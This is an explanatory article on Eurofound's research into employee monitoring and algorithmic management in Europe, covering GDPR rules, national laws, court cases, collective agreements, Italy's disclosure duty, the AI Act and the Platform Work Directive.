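# Eurofound's studies of algorithmic management and employee monitoring in European workplaces

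## Eurofound, its sources and its definitions

Eurofound (the European Foundation for the Improvement of Living and Working Conditions) is a European Union agency that studies how people in Europe live and work. Since 2020 it has published several studies on two overlapping practices, employee monitoring and algorithmic management. Employee monitoring is an employer's collection of information about employees' work activities, whether by camera, location tracker or software that logs keystrokes. Algorithmic management is the use of digital technology to do some or all of a manager's job, such as allocating tasks, drawing up rotas or checking performance. The studies examine what employers do with these tools, what national law and collective agreements allow, and how the work changes as a result. They focus on ordinary employment, and include platform workers, the couriers and drivers who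 get their jobs through an app, mainly because algorithmic management started with them.

### A tripartite agency

Eurofound dates from 1975 and has offices in Dublin and about 100 staff, according to its *Who we are*. *Regulation (EU) 2019/127 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets its current mandate, which is to supply evidence to the EU institutions, the member states and the social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations). Eurofound does not make law, but the regulation obliges the EU institutions to take its expertise into account when they need new studies before a policy decision.

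"Tripartite" refers to governments, employers and unions, each of which has one member per member state on Eurofound's management board. The European Commission appoints three more members, and the European Parliament appoints an expert who can't vote. With 27 member states, the board has 84 votes. Under Regulation (EU) 2019/127, it adopts the work programme by a two-thirds majority, which is 56 votes. Blocking the programme takes 29 votes, two more than any of the three groups has, so neither employers nor unions can decide alone whether Eurofound studies surveillance at work.

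The board also adopts the budget and appoints the executive director, whom it can remove. The director is accountable to the board but may not take instructions from any government or other outside body. The board can also set up committees to advise on the design of research projects and evaluate the findings, and the coordinators of the three groups oversee their membership. Unions and employers therefore have a say in the research itself, and it seems reasonable to read the policy conclusions as ones both sides could accept. The October 2026 report's conclusions focus on enforcing existing law, consulting employees and assessing risks. Sara Riso, the Eurofound researcher behind most of this work, has gone further in a research digest, calling on countries to modernise their laws on monitoring.

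The main outputs, in date order:

- Riso (2020), in *Employee monitoring and surveillance*: a report of 9 December on national rules, new practices and effects on job quality, with research done largely before the pandemic.
- Eurofound's *Regulatory responses to algorithmic management in the EU* (2024): an article on national laws as they stood in April of that year.
- Eurofound's *Employee monitoring* (2024): an article of 15 July on how national laws were adapting to newer monitoring technology.
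- Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025), in *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*: a review of the research literature.
- Eurofound's *AI, algorithmic management and the transformation of society, work, and employment* (2026): a concept paper of 30 April that revises the agency's framework.
- Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026): a report of 29 October based on a survey of workers.

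Riso wrote or co-wrote four of the six, according to the author lists on Eurofound's *Digitalisation* page. The vocabulary is therefore fairly consistent from one to the next, but agreement among them is weaker confirmation than agreement among separate teams would be. The 2025 review carries a warning on every page that it is a working paper and has not gone through Eurofound's full evaluation and editing.

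### Three kinds of evidence

Eurofound has a network of correspondents, organisations with local expertise that report on national policies, practices and regulations in every member state and Norway. In Spain, for example, QUIT's *Network of Eurofound Correspondents* page describes a university research centre that did the job with several partners until February 2026. For the 2020 report, the correspondents answered a semi-standardised questionnaire in late 2019. Their answers are useful for learning what a country's law requires and how people there understand it, since national experts know things that no EU-wide dataset holds. But they are a poor basis for counting anything, because a correspondent's report that a practice is spreading is an informed opinion, and with a semi-standardised questionnaire correspondents may differ in what they mention.

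The second source is a database of national legislation, part of Eurofound's European Restructuring Monitor. It goes back to 2013 and covers the EU countries and Norway. According to Eurofound's *Restructuring legislation* page, it holds only statutory rules, not collective agreements or company initiatives. It has 12 entries on algorithmic management, compared with 28 on the definition of collective dismissal. A missing entry shows at most that a country has no statute on the subject. In countries where unions and employers settle such matters by agreement, the database leaves out those rules. Age is also a problem, as the Austrian entry on monitoring, Eurofound's *Austria* (2023), carries a notice that Eurofound will not update it.

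Surveys are the only one of the three that can show how common a practice is, but their results depend on who answers. The 2019 European Company Survey asked workplaces whether they used data analytics, meaning digital tools for analysing data collected in the workplace or elsewhere, to monitor employees' performance. The European Working Conditions Survey 2024 asked 36,644 workers whether a computer program did certain things to them. As Riso and colleagues point out, the first gives a percentage of workplaces and the second a percentage of workers, so the figures can't be put in one series. A factory with 3,000 employees and a shop with 12 each count once in an unweighted list of workplaces. Managers may also know of software that employees have never noticed, while employees can report only what they see and may blame a program for a decision that a person made.

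### Monitoring and surveillance

Employers monitored employees long before computers. Riso traces the practice to the time-and-motion studies of early scientific management, in which an observer recorded how long each task took. She lists legitimate reasons for monitoring, including safety, protecting property and complying with regulations. She distinguishes monitoring, which is generally limited to work activities, from surveillance, which is more intrusive and collects a broader range of information, including some unrelated to work.

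In a research digest written after the pandemic began, Riso says surveillance can also cover personal characteristics and suggests that workers may not know about it. She also drops any sharp boundary, placing practices on a continuum from benign to intrusive. Eurofound does not try to say where on that continuum monitoring ends.

By 2024 Eurofound was describing the line between monitoring and surveillance as increasingly blurred, mostly because newer tools collect far more data than their purpose requires. An ordinary security camera records who came through a door, but when connected to software that interprets images, it can also yield information about how people behave and what they are like. Working from home blurs the line too, because an employee who uses the company laptop in the evening mixes private data with work data on a device that the employer may be tracking. Riso's digest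 also describes "function creep", in which an employer gathers information for one reason and later uses it for another. An employer can therefore start by monitoring and end up with the means for surveillance without having decided to.

The word "surveillance" therefore indicates degree, and it is somewhat loaded. When Riso wrote her 2020 report, EU legislation did not explicitly address employee monitoring, and general rules on privacy and data protected employees. Two 2024 laws now address parts of it. The AI Act covers AI systems that monitor or evaluate people at work, and the Platform Work Directive covers automated monitoring of platform workers.

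### Algorithmic management, from ride-hailing to the rota

The term "algorithmic management" comes from a 2015 paper by Lee and colleagues on ride-hailing. According to Riso and colleagues, a company could run a large workforce of drivers without the usual structure of employer and employee because software had taken over the managerial roles of allocating work, coordinating it and assessing the drivers.

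That description doesn't require an app or a self-employed driver, and later definitions dropped both. In its first article of 2024, Eurofound used a definition from a European Commission study, "computer-programmed procedures for the coordination of labour input", which would fit a warehouse or a bank as well as a taxi service. The 2026 report defines algorithmic management as the use of digital technologies to automate managerial functions fully or partly. The word "partly" is important because software on a platform typically assigns and tracks work in real time with hardly any human involvement, while in ordinary workplaces it more often assists existing managers, who still make the decisions. Riso and colleagues attribute the spread of algorithmic management to cheaper technology and greater computing power, and also to remote work during the pandemic, which accelerated it.

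The resulting concept is very broad. The literature that Riso and colleagues review divides it by what the software manages: who does the work (screening CVs, scheduling shifts), how they do it (giving instructions, tracking activity), and the results (rating performance, recommending a bonus or a dismissal). The 2026 report uses a much narrower measure. Eurofound counts an employee as subject to algorithmic management if a computer program allocates their tasks, determines their working hours or monitors their performance. This measure, which Eurofound itself calls a simplification, leaves out hiring, pay and dismissal.

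Performance monitoring by software therefore belongs to both of Eurofound's subjects. Monitoring can also occur without algorithmic management, as when a supervisor watches a camera feed, and a rota program that uses only people's availability manages them without monitoring them.

Algorithmic management does not have to involve artificial intelligence. A supermarket, for example, can draw up its rota with a rule-based program, which follows instructions that somebody wrote: six cashiers on Saturdays and three on Tuesdays, nobody working more than five days in a row, late shifts taken in turn. A cashier can find out why she has the late shift, because a particular rule put her there. A system that learns from data instead uses records of past sales, the weather and staff absences to estimate how many customers will come on Saturday, and perhaps how likely each cashier is to turn up. It builds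 the rota from those estimates, which change as new records arrive. A cashier may lose her Saturday shifts because of a pattern the system found in the records, and her manager may be unable to tell her what it was.

Either program could publish the rota by itself or give the manager a draft to approve, so whether a system learns is a separate question from whether a person makes the decision. Riso and colleagues think that fully automated systems for complex decisions are more likely to be the kind that learns.

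The 2026 report also uses the terms job demands, job resources and job strain to describe effects on employees. Job demands are what a job requires of a worker, such as pace, long hours or emotional effort. Job resources are what helps the worker meet those demands, such as autonomy, support and the chance to use skills. Eurofound uses "job strain" to mean that the demands exceed the resources.

### From three vectors of change to four

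Eurofound's definitions are based on a framework that Fernández-Macías (2018) drew up for the agency in *Automation, digitisation and platforms*. It sorts the effects of digital technology on work into three "vectors of change". Automation replaces human input with machine input for some tasks. Digitisation uses sensors and other devices to turn parts of a physical process into digital information and back again. Coordination by platforms uses digital networks to organise transactions by algorithm. Algorithmic management involves all three, since it automates some of what managers do, needs the data that digitisation supplies, and in its purest form is how platforms run.

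The concept paper of April 2026 lists four drivers: automation, augmentation, digitisation and platformisation. Augmentation is new, and covers technology that helps a person do a task without taking it over. The 2025 review had put decision-support tools, such as a dashboard or a suggested rota, under automation, where they fit badly, which is probably why augmentation got its own heading. The change came late, as an earlier announcement of the paper still listed three drivers. The term "platformisation" also shifts the emphasis from platforms themselves to the spread of their methods elsewhere.

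A month later, Fernández-Macías (2026), in a framework for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, still used the three vectors of digitisation, automation and platformisation. The number of vectors matters little here, because they are a way of sorting technologies and the survey questions on algorithmic management would be the same under either scheme.

### The legal basics

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Two of its articles come up repeatedly in Eurofound's work.

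Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists the exceptions as express consent, necessity for a contract and authorisation by law; even then the person must have safeguards, which may include the right to have a human intervene.

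Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. It may apply if the supermarket's rule-based program publishes a rota that no one has reviewed, provided that the rota affects the cashier seriously enough. It does not apply if a manager really considers the learning system's draft, however opaque that draft is. The AI Act applies only to software that counts as AI, so it could cover the learning system but not the rule-based program. It is harder to tell whether Article 22 applies when a manager approves whatever the screen shows.

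Under the GDPR, consent is only one of several possible legal grounds for using personal data, so Riso overstates the law when she gives the employee's prior informed consent as an example of what it requires before monitoring begins. Her example also fits poorly with the guidance she goes on to quote from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities. According to the Board, consent "cannot and should not be" the basis for most data processing at work, because employees can seldom refuse freely.

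Article 88 allows member states to add more specific rules on employees' data, by law or by collective agreement. The purposes it names include recruitment, the planning and organisation of work, and dismissal. Member states do not have to add such rules, which is a large part of why the protection of monitored employees differs so much between countries. Eurofound maps these differences.

Employees also have rights as a group. Directive 2002/14/EC entitles their representatives to information and consultation about substantial changes in work organisation. National laws seldom mention monitoring devices as an example, but Eurofound considers that introducing them would be such a change. Under information and consultation, the employer must tell the representatives about the plan and hear their opinion, but may go ahead over their objections. Co-determination is a stronger right, under which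 the employer needs their agreement. In Austria, according to Eurofound, an employer who wants a control system that affects human dignity must first get the consent of the works council, the elected body that represents the employees. Without that consent, the system is unlawful and the employer must remove it. The directive guarantees only information and consultation, so any power representatives have to stop a system comes from national law or an agreement.

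## The 2020 report on national rules and collective agreements

The first chapter of Riso's 2020 report describes the law on employee monitoring in the 27 EU member states, Norway and the UK. It relies on what Eurofound's correspondents reported in late 2019, so it predates the laws on algorithmic management passed since 2021. The chapter covers only employees, not freelancers or platform workers.

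Her main finding is that most national laws were technologically neutral, meaning they set general rules that applied, at least in principle, to any kind of monitoring. A law might require monitoring to be proportionate, for example, without mentioning cameras or keystrokes. She also concludes that the law was struggling to keep up with technology. These two claims are harder to reconcile than she suggests, because a general rule doesn't go out of date when somebody invents a new device. But such a rule doesn't tell an employer whether a particular device is lawful, and the data protection authorities in Greece, Malta and Hungary issued guidelines to fill that gap.

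Some of Riso's evidence suggests that the problem lies more with employers than with the law. Norway's data protection authority considered the country's legislation largely sufficient, and its director blamed the attitudes and limited knowledge of many employers. In a 2019 survey of 140 Norwegian employers, 36% had no guidelines on monitoring.

A few countries did have rules on newer technology, but these differed. French employers that wanted fingerprint readers at the door had to document why badges or passwords would not be secure enough. Portugal allowed employers to use biometric data only to record attendance and control access. Cyprus barred employers from using fingerprint clocks solely to record attendance or hours.

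The entries in the country table are uneven. Spain's contains only the remark that "digital rights" are a new concept, while Romania's lists five conditions for monitoring employees, followed by a statement that employers have no right to supervise them in the workplace. Only eight of the 29 entries mention GPS. Its absence from the others may reflect what the correspondents thought worth reporting as much as what the law contained.

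### Vetoes, purposes and rights

Austria and Germany give employee representatives a veto over some forms of monitoring. In Austria, works councils can veto measures that affect human dignity, which include GPS tracking but not the recording of working time. Using video to monitor performance is illegal there. If a workplace has no works council, the employer can make an agreement with each employee instead. This seems a weak point, since an employee negotiating alone has little power to refuse. In Germany, the works council must approve monitoring by camera or GPS. German law also limits monitoring directly. In 2017, the Federal Labour Court overturned the dismissal of a woman whose employer had used a keylogger to catch her using her work computer for private purposes. The court considered the software disproportionate because the employer had no prior suspicion of a crime.

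According to Riso, Swedish employers must negotiate with the unions, but negotiations can end without agreement. Her summary overstates the Swedish requirement by grouping Sweden with Finland and the Netherlands as countries that require agreement or co-determination. The summary also omits Croatia, where an employer needs the consent of employee representatives for continuous monitoring but only has to consult them about other kinds.

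Portugal and Italy limit the purposes for which employers may monitor workers. The Portuguese Labour Code lets employers use remote surveillance to protect workers, clients and property, but not to check performance. Italy's Workers' Statute allows monitoring for organisational and production needs, safety and the protection of company assets, but requires a collective agreement or an administrative authorisation. The statute explicitly prohibited remote monitoring until a reform in 2015 loosened the rules, which remained among the stricter regimes.

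Rules that limit the purposes of monitoring protect employees even where they have no representatives. But these rules are hard to enforce, because the same recording can serve both a permitted purpose and a forbidden one. The electronics retailer Media Markt said its secret cameras were for security and staff safety, but in 2013 the Dutch data protection authority found that the company was using them to review individual employees' performance, and ruled this unlawful.

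Spain's Organic Law 3/2018 gives employees a right to privacy when they use their employer's devices, requires employers to set criteria for monitoring them through those devices, and adds a right to disconnect outside working hours. It leaves much of the detail to collective bargaining, so its practical value depends on what unions can negotiate. Riso found no national law, in Spain or elsewhere, that linked the right to disconnect to the digital monitoring of remote workers.

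Luxembourg, by contrast, loosened its rules when it adapted its law to the GDPR in 2018. It deleted the Labour Code's definition of surveillance and allowed surveillance for any purpose, subject to conditions. Employers no longer needed prior authorisation from the data protection commission, but they had to document their compliance and inform employees and their representatives. The Chamber of Employees, which represents workers, objected that this created legal uncertainty. France also replaced prior authorisation with checks afterwards, so part of the change reflects the GDPR's general approach. In Romania and Slovakia, however, the rules became stricter under the GDPR.

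### One employer, several legal systems

Suppose a heating company wants GPS trackers in its vans to plan better routes, recover stolen vans and check technicians' locations against their timesheets. The table applies the rules that Riso reports to this case. The Italian, Portuguese, Luxembourg and Norwegian rows are inferred from general rules, because Riso's entries for those countries do not mention GPS.

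| Country | Before fitting the trackers | Limits on their use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | Works council's consent, or an agreement with each employee if there is no council | Respect for human dignity |
| Netherlands | Works council's permission | Safety, theft prevention or suspected crime |
| Finland | Cooperation negotiations | Working hours only |
| Italy | Collective agreement or administrative authorisation | Organisation, production, safety and assets, but no direct monitoring of work |
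| Portugal | Notice to employees | Protection of people and property, but no checks on performance |
| Luxembourg | Notice to employees and their representatives | Any purpose, if the employer meets the legal conditions |
| Norway | Notice to employees and discussion with shop stewards | A legitimate and continuing need, met proportionately |

Using GPS to recover stolen vans would be acceptable almost anywhere. Route planning is less widely accepted. Greek guidelines allow GPS for "business optimisation", but the Dutch list doesn't include that purpose. Even safety may not justify monitoring in the Netherlands, where in 2015 the authority ordered the haulier De Rooy Transport to stop recording its drivers on video, although the company said it was trying to improve road safety.

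Checking timesheets is the riskiest of the three aims. In 2013 the Norwegian authority fined a company €10,000 for comparing timesheets with GPS data. In the same year the Vienna Higher Regional Court ruled on a case very like the example. A heating company had dismissed a technician after he removed a tracking device that it had put in his van without his consent. The court found the dismissal unjustified because the device could have shown exactly where he was, which amounted to a permanent check on his performance.

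An employer that tracks drivers through their phones instead of their vans can still violate their privacy. Spain's National Court ruled that the fast-food chain Telepizza had violated its riders' privacy by requiring them to use a location app on their own smartphones. The court also found that the company had not properly informed and consulted the union representatives.

### Why consent is a weak basis

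If the heating company asked each driver to sign a consent form, a driver who worries about her job couldn't easily refuse. Consent is also a poor legal basis for the employer. According to JD Supra's *The Hellenic DPA has issued an opinion regarding the appropriate legal basis*, the Greek data protection authority holds that an employer relying on consent must stop using the data once an employee withdraws consent, and cannot switch to another legal basis. Any driver could therefore make the company stop tracking her van at any time.

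The Greek authority set out this view in a 2019 case against PwC Business Solutions, part of the accounting firm PwC. Following a complaint that employees had to consent to the company's use of their personal data, it fined the company €150,000. The EDPB's *Company fined 150,000 euros for infringements of the GDPR* (2019), which reproduces the authority's press release, lists three violations:

- The company chose the wrong legal basis.
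- It gave employees the false impression that it was relying on their consent, when it was really using another basis that it had never told them about.
- It shifted the burden of proving compliance onto the employees.

The authority also gave the company three months to correct the legal basis for processing its employees' data. Riso writes that PwC should have refrained from processing this data once the GDPR applied, but that goes too far, because no company could pay its staff without processing their data. The case is also weaker evidence about monitoring than its place in her report suggests. PwC Greece responded that, according to the decision, it had never forced employees to consent or monitored their communication tools. The main point about consent still holds, since it applies to monitoring data as much as to payroll data.

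Riso contradicts herself on consent, presenting it as a GDPR requirement on the same page as the European Data Protection Board's advice against relying on it. The Dutch entry in her table has the same problem, since it rejects employees' consent as a valid ground for processing their data but lists their prior consent as a condition for monitoring. Treating an employee's agreement as an extra safeguard under national law, separate from the legal ground under the GDPR, could reconcile these statements. The report never makes this distinction, but Riso comes close to it in Eurofound's *COVID-19* (2020), a blog post published on the same day, which says that national law might require consent but that it "can hardly be meaningful" given the imbalance of power.

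### The tests from Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court, hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. (Riso's footnote on it opens with the right to protection of personal data, which comes from Article 8 of a different document, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.)

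The main case is about a Romanian employee, Bărbulescu, whose employer had told him to set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. The company prohibited personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week and gave him a 45-page transcript of conversations with his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

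The Strasbourg court ruled in Bărbulescu's favour in 2017, not in 2016 as Riso writes. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* judgment, a Chamber of the Court found no violation of Article 8 on 12 January 2016. The Grand Chamber, which rehears important cases, found a violation on 5 September 2017, by eleven votes to six according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Surveillance at workplace* (2022). It found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect Bărbulescu because they had not properly weighed his privacy against the company's interests, or even established whether the company warned him before it began monitoring. It did not forbid employers from reading such messages in all cases.

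The Grand Chamber listed six factors that national courts should consider:

- whether the employer told the employee about the monitoring, clearly and in advance;
- how far the monitoring went, including how long it lasted, how many people saw the results, and whether it captured the content of messages or only their flow;
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier if it reads the content;
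- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what happened to the employee as a result, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim;
- whether the employee had adequate safeguards, especially against an employer reading messages without prior warning.

The employee must also be able to bring the matter before a court. A ban on personal use does not by itself justify monitoring, because "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

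In López Ribalda, decided on 17 October 2019, the Grand Chamber applied the same factors to video. The manager of a Spanish supermarket suspected theft after months of stock losses. The company told staff about the cameras at the entrances but not about hidden ones aimed at the checkouts. It dismissed employees based on the hidden cameras' footage, and five of them complained to the Court that Spanish law had entitled them to a warning about the cameras. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Video surveillance at work*, the Grand Chamber overturned an earlier judgment and found no violation, so this time the reversal favoured the employer.

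In explaining its decision, the European Court of Human Rights noted that the filming lasted ten days, covered an area open to the public, and stopped once the company had identified those responsible. Only the manager, the company's legal representative and a union representative watched the recordings before the employees learned of them. The court added that warning the employees might have defeated the purpose of the filming. The judges called the right to information fundamental and wrote that only an overriding public or private interest could justify withholding it. Reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, together with large losses, could be enough, but "the slightest suspicion" could not. They also said that European standards do not seem to require consent to video surveillance, only clear information beforehand, which supports the sceptical view of consent in Riso's report.

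Riso concludes from these judgments that employers must use the least intrusive method. The Court is a little more lenient. In López Ribalda, it thought the Spanish courts could have examined alternatives to hidden cameras more closely, but it still found no violation. Courts weigh the factors after a dispute has begun, so these factors give the heating company less certainty than a Dutch list of permitted purposes would.

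The Court eventually decided a case about GPS in a company car on 13 December 2022. A Portuguese medical representative knew that his employer had fitted a tracker to record the distances he drove, including on private trips. He lost his job because of the tracker's data. The Court found no violation, largely because the Portuguese appeal court had considered only the distances, which the company needed to control its expenses.

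### Agreements in Belgium and Norway

Belgian unions and employers set rules on video surveillance at work in collective agreement No. 68, which they concluded in the National Labour Council on 16 June 1998. The agreement applies whether or not the employer keeps the images. Eurofound reported at the time that it permitted surveillance for four purposes and required employers to inform and consult. Secret cameras are incompatible with the agreement, according to a guide published by the NPSA, a British security agency.

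Agreement No. 81, of 26 April 2002, deals with the monitoring of internet use and email. It was thought to be the first of its kind in Europe, according to Eurofound's *Agreement on protection of employees' on-line privacy* (2002). According to the introduction to the *Convention collective de travail 81 du 26 avril 2002* (2002), running a computer system often inherently involves means of monitoring, for instance to prevent network congestion. An employer can therefore become able to monitor its staff without buying anything for that purpose.

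These agreements are nearly as binding as legislation. Dekeyser (2003), in *Internet op het werk en privacy*, notes that a royal decree of 12 June 2002 made No. 81 binding on the whole private sector. But each agreement covers a particular technology, and neither was written for GPS. A Belgian employer that tracks its vans by GPS has to rely on general privacy principles and, if it has at least 50 workers, on an older agreement, No. 39 of 1983. ITF's *Belgian National Collective Labour Agreement on New Technology* says that agreement requires information and consultation on the social consequences of new technology.

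Norway took a more general approach that does not depend on the technology. *Basic Agreement 2018* (2018), between the main union confederation, LO, and the main employers' organisation, NHO, includes a supplementary agreement on control measures in enterprises. Employers must discuss the design, introduction and evaluation of any control measure with employee representatives. Riso notes that evaluation involves the representatives again once the system is running. Discussion doesn't always produce agreement, as at the telecoms company Telenor, where the two sides disagreed over software that captured the screens and recorded the voices of 400 customer service employees. In 2018 the data protection authority declared the practice illegal, and Telenor stopped.

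### Union and employer positions, and the 2020 European agreement

By 2020, unions generally wanted binding rules and a say before employers installed monitoring systems. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) had called in 2016 for an EU directive on privacy at work. Britain's Trades Union Congress wanted unions to have a legal right to agree to electronic monitoring in advance, which would amount to a veto. UNI Global Union, an international federation for service workers, was already addressing algorithmic management as well as monitoring, and urged its members to negotiate "algorithmic use agreements" covering transparency, fairness and access to data.

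Employers' organisations defended monitoring for legitimate purposes and worried more about the cost of regulation. BusinessEurope welcomed the GDPR but wanted employers to be free to use every legal means of processing data, and asked the European Commission to consider the effect on artificial intelligence in Europe. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, called some GDPR requirements burdensome and expensive. Unions and employers agreed on some things. In Britain, for example, both the unions and the employers' confederation were uneasy about companies implanting microchips in staff. Riso found that monitoring was not a high priority for either side in much of eastern Europe.

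The European organisations agreed on some points in June 2020, when they signed a framework agreement on digitalisation. They had negotiated it from June 2019 to March 2020, according to ETUC's *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022). The agreement (European Social Partners, 2020) covers all employees and employers in the public and private sectors, but includes platform workers only if national law treats them as employees. Its four themes are skills, connecting and disconnecting, human control over artificial intelligence, and human dignity and surveillance.

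The agreement warns that surveillance can compromise human dignity and worsen working conditions. It recommends that employers collect data only for a concrete and transparent purpose, and that employee representatives be able to raise questions about data, consent and surveillance. If an employer uses artificial intelligence in recruitment, evaluation, promotion or dismissal, it should inform those affected, who could request human intervention or contest the decision. These points meet several union demands, but they appear under the heading "Measures to be considered", so an employer that considers them but does not adopt them still complies with the agreement.

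The agreement commits the signatories' member organisations to promote and implement measures "where necessary", within three years and according to each country's own procedures. It relies on those organisations to act, with no EU directive behind it. Riso describes its adoption as the start of a five-stage implementation process, which could give the impression of a European timetable. The stages are really a cycle for management and employee representatives to go through together:

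1. Explore the subject and build trust.
2. Map the benefits and risks.
3. Agree on a strategy.
4. Adopt measures, perhaps after a pilot.
5. Review the results, and start again if necessary.

At the heating company, this would mean discussing what the trackers were for before buying them, and perhaps trying them in a few vans.

Under the agreement, national organisations were to report to the European Social Dialogue Committee, which would publish a summary table in each of the first three years and a full report in the fourth. If a country's organisations had still not reported or implemented anything after four years, the European signatories would work with them to find "the best way forward", but the agreement provides no penalty.

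## New laws and bargaining on algorithmic management, 2021 to 2026

Riso and colleagues write that the national and sectoral organisations that followed up the 2020 framework agreement worked mostly on digital skills and on when employees should be reachable, and made slower progress on human control of AI and protection from surveillance. Legislators did somewhat more, and Eurofound described their work in two 2024 articles, one in May on algorithmic management and one in July on monitoring.

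### Monitoring rules after the pandemic

Several of the new monitoring rules cover people who work from home. Demand for monitoring software jumped during the pandemic and has not fallen since, according to Eurofound. In 2021 Greece prohibited employers from using webcams to monitor teleworkers' performance. Cyprus followed in December 2023 with a ban on evaluating employees by webcam or "other invasive technological methods". Portugal has instead required employers since 2021 to tell remote workers what monitoring devices and programs they use and how these work.

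The Greek ban covers only webcams. An employer might still install software that takes screenshots of an employee's screen every few minutes, and only general data protection rules would indicate whether that was lawful. Few countries explicitly outlaw spyware or keyloggers. The Cypriot wording is broader, but someone will have to decide which methods are invasive. These laws partly abandon the technological neutrality that Riso found in 2020. Employers and employees now know the rules on webcams, but the rules on future monitoring products remain unclear.

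Slovenia and Denmark changed their rules on workplace video in 2023. Slovenian employers must now consult unions and the works council or other employee representatives before they install cameras. Danish employers may use cameras for security and crime prevention, but not to monitor efficiency. Eurofound's main concern about video is computer vision, software that interprets images. Employers used it during the pandemic to check that staff kept their distance and wore protective equipment. A shop could also use it with its anti-theft cameras to time how long each cashier takes per customer. Danish law forbids this, but employees would have trouble finding out that it was happening.

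Bulgaria's 2024 amendment to its Labour Code is different because it applies to decisions, whatever device supplied the data. Employers of remote workers must verify the decisions that algorithms make in managing their work. How much this protects workers depends on what counts as verifying. A manager who has many decisions to confirm and doesn't know how the software reached them will probably confirm them all. Fink (2025), cited by Riso and colleagues, found that people who oversee automated systems often defer to them too much unless they have training, time and real authority to overrule them.

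Most member states still have no specific rules on employers' monitoring of employees' social media, although the GDPR applies even to posts that anyone can read. Some employers use software that scans employees' accounts, for example to guess who is likely to resign.

### Spain, Germany and the Netherlands

As of April 2024, the vast majority of European countries had no laws on algorithmic management, according to Eurofound, and legislators had started with platform work. Spain's Riders' Law of 2021 presumes that delivery riders are employees. It also requires all employers to disclose to employee representatives the parameters and logic of algorithms or AI systems that affect working conditions, employment or the profiling of workers.

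This duty would cover a supermarket's rota program whether it followed fixed rules or learned from data. It would seem to apply even if a manager approved each draft rota, since the software would still affect working conditions. The representatives could find out, for instance, that the program used absence records, and could object, but they could not stop it. Employees in a shop without representatives might learn nothing.

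Germany's Works Council Modernisation Act of 2021 gives works councils a say over AI, but Eurofound's publications differ on how much. The May 2024 article mentions a right to information and consultation when an employer uses AI to select staff or plan work processes. Riso and colleagues write that the act extended works councils' co-determination over monitoring devices to AI systems, which would let a council refuse a system. The difference may be smaller in practice, because works councils already had a veto over monitoring devices, and software that schedules or rates people usually records what they do. The act also gives works councils access to outside technical experts.

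The Netherlands opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022. Eurofound presents it as an alternative to legislation, but it offers employees little. The register is for government bodies, so it would not list a private warehouse's software for setting work targets. The government encouraged these bodies to take part, and no published rules set out what an entry must contain. One entry describes a municipality's tool for checking documents and comparing faces.

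### Italy's disclosure duty

Italy adopted a broad duty to disclose algorithmic management in 2022 and narrowed it a year later:

1. Legislative Decree 104/2022 implemented an EU directive on transparent and predictable working conditions. The directive does not directly address algorithmic management, but the Italian decree required employers to declare its use in any aspect of employment, including recruitment, work organisation, evaluation and dismissal. Employers also had to describe the types of data used to train the system and the measures protecting the data.
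2. The decree left unclear who should receive this information. A dispute came before the Palermo court in April 2023, and Eurofound cites it as a case in which an employer that had not complied faced a charge of anti-union conduct.
3. Law No. 85 of July 2023 settled that question in the unions' favour, since employers must now inform unions as well as individual workers. But it also limited the duty to fully automated systems and exempted those protected by industrial or commercial secrecy.

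The table applies the 2023 rules, as Eurofound summarises them, to some common tools. The 2022 version would have covered all five.

| Tool | What the manager does | Must the employer disclose it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program that publishes the rota | Nothing | Yes, unless secrecy protects it |
| Program that drafts the rota | Approves or changes the draft | No |
| Software that rejects CVs below a certain score | Nothing | Yes, unless secrecy protects it |
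| Software that ranks CVs | Chooses whom to interview | No |
| Dashboard showing each agent's call times | Decides on bonuses and warnings | No |

Eurofound writes in the same article that companies' current systems do not fully automate decisions. If so, the amended duty applies to hardly any of them. An employer with a fully automated system might also avoid the duty by having a supervisor approve each result. The secrecy exemption weakens the duty further, because many employers buy their software from vendors that keep how it works confidential. Italy's older restrictions on remote monitoring still apply, so an employer may need a collective agreement or an authorisation for the dashboard.

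Riso and colleagues present the 2022 decree as a notable example that other governments may follow, but do not mention the 2023 amendment, which greatly weakened it.

### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive avoids the Italian problem by covering systems that "take or support" significant decisions, so platforms cannot escape it by adding a person who approves whatever the software proposes. The directive gives people who work through platforms the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest those decisions. Platform workers can also call on outside experts.

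Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Some were evidently late, as Human Rights Watch was still urging governments to adopt the necessary laws on 30 November (*EU*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that the Commission asked for swift and full implementation when the deadline came. But even full implementation would not help cashiers or warehouse employees, however closely their employers' software resembled a platform's.

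The AI Act applies to ordinary employment and classifies AI systems for recruitment and work management as high-risk. These systems are subject to duties on risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, most of which fall on the provider. Pape (2026), in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, notes that employers only have to inform workers before using such a system and ensure human oversight.

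The act still does not cover rule-based rota programs, and *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) calls for new legislation to close this gap. Even when the act applies, employees learn little from it directly, because its transparency rules are mainly meant to help employers use and supervise the system.

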